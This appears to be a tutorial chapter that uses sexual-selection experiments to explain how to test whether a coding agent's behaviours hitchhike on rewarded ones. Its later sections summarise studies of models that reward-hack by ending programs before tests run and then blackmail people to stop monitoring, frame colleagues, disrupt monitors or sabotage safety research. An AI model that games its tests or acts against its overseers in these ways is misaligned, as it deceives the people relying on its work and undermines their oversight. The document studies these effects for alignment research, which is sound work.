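Stanford University's *Sexual Selection* reports that the males' mating success did not differ significantly before Andersson altered tail lengths. Afterwards, the males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests and those with shortened tails the fewest. The males with shortened tails held their territories as long as the others did, which counts against the idea that long tails help by keeping rivals away. Andersson had no DNA tests, so he couldn't confirm who fathered the chicks.

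The result also depends on how fitness is measured. Pryke, Andersson and Lawes (2001), in *Sexual Selection of Multiple Handicaps in the Red-Collared Widowbird*, found that females of a related species choose males by tail length and disregard, or even select against, the red collar. They suggest that the collar matters in contests between males. An experiment that measured only female choice could miss this function. Similarly, an experiment on a coding agent could miss the value of comments if it counted passed tests but left out the reviewer's mark.

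Changing a male's tail length shows how it affects him now, but not why tails became long. To watch a trait change without being favoured, biologists have to control selection over generations. In the mouse experiments that Gould and Lewontin cited, breeders selected only on body size, so their choices put no direct selection on brain size, but it changed too. An unselected line, like the one kept beside the tall and short lines of *Brassica rapa*, shows how much a trait would have changed without the breeders' selection. Breeders can't control selection completely, because some of the chosen parents may leave more surviving young than others, and brain size could affect how many they leave.

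### Four experiments on a policy

Similar experiments can test whether the coding agent's long comments hitchhiked on testing. The table gives the predictions for comments that directly raise the return and for comments that don't affect it. The last column is for a behaviour such as opening the log, which helps only by leading to more repaired bugs.

| Experiment | Targeted | Hitchhiker | Useful through another behaviour |
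|---|---|---|---|
| Force or forbid the behaviour at run time | Forbidding it lowers the return | Forbidding it leaves the return unchanged | Forbidding it lowers the return |
| Retrain so that it can't affect the return | It rises less, or not at all | It still rises as much | It rises less, or not at all |
| Penalise it lightly | It settles at a lower level, with some loss of return | It keeps falling, with no lasting loss | It settles at a lower level, with some loss of return |
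| Break the coupling but keep the reward | It still rises | It stops rising | It still rises |

(A harmful hitchhiker would differ in the first row, because forbidding it would raise the return.)

The last two columns differ in every row, whereas the regression gave both behaviours a slope of zero when it held bug-fixing fixed. The simplest way to detect the difference is to forbid the behaviour. An agent that can't open the log repairs fewer bugs, and this test doesn't require holding the number of repairs constant or drawing a causal diagram.

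### Forcing and forbidding

An investigator can delete the comments from the finished code before the reviewer model reads it, or stop the agent from writing them. If the return falls in both cases, the reviewer probably rewards comments. If it falls only in the second, the comments probably help the agent write better code, a benefit that the first test alone would miss.

This experiment can use the same tasks with and without comments, which makes it fairly cheap. Suppose each task pays 0 or 1, and that removing comments changes the result on 10% of tasks, equally often for better and for worse. With 1,000 tasks, the average difference has a standard error of √0.10/√1,000 = 0.01. (The numbers in this and the next two subsections are invented, and the calculations are added here for illustration.)

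Removing the behaviour also works as a test on a policy that has stopped improving, where the regression slope is close to zero. In the earlier example, the slope of return on testing fell steadily from 0.5 to zero as testing rose by 5 units. Another unit of testing would not raise return, but removing all 5 units would lower it by 1.25 (5 units × an average slope of 0.25).

But forcing or forbidding one behaviour may disturb others. If the software blocks the symbol that opens a comment, the agent may continue with strange code it would never normally write, and the return would then fall even if comments are useless. A control like Andersson's reglued tails would interrupt the agent at the same points but let it write the comment anyway, which measures the effect of the interruption. The software could instead resample each step until the agent produces one without a comment. The text would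 then be the agent's own, though steps without comments may also differ in other ways from steps with them.

Another behaviour may also compensate for the forbidden one, as rereading can for testing, and the investigator then has to forbid both to see that either matters. Comments that began as hitchhikers can become useful later, so the investigator should repeat the experiment on checkpoints from the period when comments were getting longer.

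### Retraining without the payoff

Retraining tests more directly how the behaviour arose during training. It sets β to zero for comments and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged, which makes it the closest counterpart to breeding for body size alone. Any remaining rise in comments must come from coupling, noise or the optimiser.

In the earlier two-phase example, comments rose by 4.8 units, partly because the reviewer rewarded them in the first phase. If the reviewer never saw the comments and K stayed the same, comments would rise by only 2.1 units. Testing would rise by 2.8 units instead of 3.7, since the reward for comments had also been raising testing through their coupling. A useful comparison is therefore the rise in comments per unit rise in testing, which would fall from 1.30 to 0.75. If comments had been pure hitchhikers, this ratio would have been 0.75 in both runs, even if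 one run learned faster.

Making a behaviour unable to affect the return can be difficult. If the agent uses its comments to plan, the software should delete them both before the reviewer reads them and from the files the agent reads later. Even then, a comment may help the agent write the next line of code. For log-reading, the environment could show a log from an unrelated task. Confirming that the reward has no term for opening logs is not enough, because reading them could still help the agent earn reward, and the continued rise in log-reading would then look like hitchhiking.

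The new run may also take a different path from the original. Svensson illustrates this with populations that have different starting points and trait correlations and take different curved routes to the same peak. A retrained agent might learn to reread its code instead of running tests, and rereading might not be coupled to comments. Starting from a checkpoint just before the original rise and using the same task order keeps the runs closer together. Running several seeds for each version would show how much the paths vary by chance.

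### A light penalty

It seems natural to penalise comments slightly and conclude that they were hitchhikers if the return doesn't suffer. But coupling makes the first result misleading. Suppose the penalty is c for each unit of behaviour j. Compared with an unpenalised step, one plain gradient step then changes the behaviours by an extra −ηcKe_j, where e_j again picks out behaviour j. To first order, the original return changes by

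βᵀ(−ηcKe_j) = −ηcS_j,

where S = Kβ. The immediate loss therefore depends on S, which includes indirect selection, and not on β. In the example with K = [[4, 3], [3, 9]] and β = (0.5, 0), comments earn nothing, but penalising them still lowers the return by 1.5ηc because it also reduces testing.

Further training can restore the testing while keeping comments short, so the investigator should wait until the policy settles. It is easier to start with a policy that has already converged, because S is then zero. While testing is still rising, a penalty below the 0.17 calculated earlier won't shorten comments.

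When a behaviour is penalised, how far it falls is more informative than the change in return. Suppose the return curves downwards around the best level of a targeted behaviour, with γ = −0.1, and the penalty is 0.05 per unit. If the other behaviours can stay fixed, the policy settles 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 units lower and loses only 0.05²/(2 × 0.1) = 0.0125 of return, which would be hard to detect. A hitchhiker that has no effect on the return would keep falling, because lowering it loses no return.

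The agent may learn a substitute, though. If the reviewer rewards explanations, an agent penalised for writing comments might move its explanations into long variable names or the summary of its work. Comments would then disappear without reducing the return, so a targeted behaviour would look like a hitchhiker. Scoring explanations wherever they appear would reveal the substitution. Similarly, an agent without access to logs may rerun the failing program to see the error, which would hide the value of reading logs.

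### Reward hacking and a changed prompt

Nadaf's activation filter also blocked the behaviour that training was meant to teach, so it was not a clean test of breaking a coupling. A more successful case involves *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its task is scored.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. A system prompt describing reward hacking as acceptable during training largely prevented this spread, although the models still cheated. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*. Jose and Stastny summarise the findings in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026).

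Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on the openly available Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by, for example, ending the program before any test ran. After training, they scored its conduct on ten measures, including whether it would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand its own role. The training tasks didn't reward such conduct, so any increase was a side effect.

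Ordinary training produced nearly 100% reward hacking and a clear rise in misalignment. Runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise. Adding an inoculation prompt left the hacking in place but kept misalignment close to the level of models that had never hacked. With five runs for each condition, this is good evidence that the misalignment hitchhiked on reward hacking and that the prompt's framing affected the link between them. Patching the flaws before training removed the reward for hacking, and the resulting models were also less misaligned.

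Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, had less success at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models learned to hack consistently, but misalignment spread inconsistently. In a test of six prompt variants on a 7-billion-parameter model, the highest rates of disrupting monitors and framing colleagues occurred with inoculation prompts. This isn't strong evidence against the technique, because each variant had only one run and there was little misalignment to prevent. The same model's misalignment rate averaged only about 4% in the main experiment, so the link between hacking and misalignment was too weak to provide a good test of whether the prompts could break it.

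### Beliefs that did not break the link

Jose and Stastny also tried to break the coupling before reinforcement learning began. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults in training environments. Afterwards, the model described reward hacking favourably, even under adversarial questioning, and approved of its own hacks more often.

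The documents nevertheless made the side effect worse. Over four runs, overall misalignment scores after reward hacking ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without the documents. Part of this increase was present before reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail test. But reward hacking then raised misalignment much further, so the documents did not inoculate the model.

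Another set of about 19,000 documents linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their outcomes. Neither these documents nor reward hacking alone greatly changed how often the model gave consequentialist answers, but the two together did. So documents could create a new coupling, as in Hahm and colleagues' experiments, but didn't remove an old one. Jose and Stastny suggest that the association between reward hacking and misalignment comes from pretraining, which used far more text than their documents contained. They tested only one model and caution that a larger or better-designed set of documents might remove it. A model's stated beliefs don't reliably show which of its behaviours are coupled, so an investigator learns more by measuring how further training changes those behaviours.

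### Has the coupling broken, or is it hidden?

An inoculation prompt may confine misalignment to particular contexts instead of preventing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models could behave well in standard tests and badly when a prompt resembled the training prompt. Even a harmless prompt of similar form could trigger the misalignment, and so could one with the opposite meaning. (These models learned from examples. Training them on their own answers, or including written reasoning, reduced the problem without eliminating it.)

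Another remedy, diluting bad data with good data, showed the same weakness. When 90% of GPT-4o's fine-tuning data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful chat, misalignment stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but rose to 25.0% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. An investigator who used only the standard questions would have concluded that the coupling was gone.

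The rewarded behaviour may become conditional too. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models hacked nearly 100% of the time with the inoculation prompt used in training, but almost never without it. If such a model also showed no misalignment without the prompt, the two behaviours could still be coupled, because the reward hacking would be missing as well. An experiment therefore has to measure both behaviours in the same contexts, with and without the training prompt.

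Some of the benefit of inoculation prompting may come from testing with a different prompt from the one used in training. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) tried irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In their insecure-code experiment, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment. Rewording the inoculation prompt across the training examples, so that the model could not associate its behaviour with one fixed phrase, eliminated the reduction.

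Irrelevant prompts are therefore a useful control, like the tails that Andersson cut and reglued. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* includes this control. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts of this kind worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing, so a changed context can't explain all of the effect in those models.

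A prompt that beats a placebo can still lead to the wrong conclusion if it asks for the behaviour under investigation. *Inoculation Prompting* describes models trained on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When an instruction to speak Spanish was added during training, a model learned to use capitals but still answered in English without the instruction. Spanish wasn't a hitchhiker, because the training examples taught it directly, yet the prompt stopped the model from adopting it generally. A prompt for checking whether comments hitchhiked on testing should therefore change how the agent interprets testing and not mention comments, much as MacDiarmid and colleagues changed the meaning of reward hacking without asking for sabotage.
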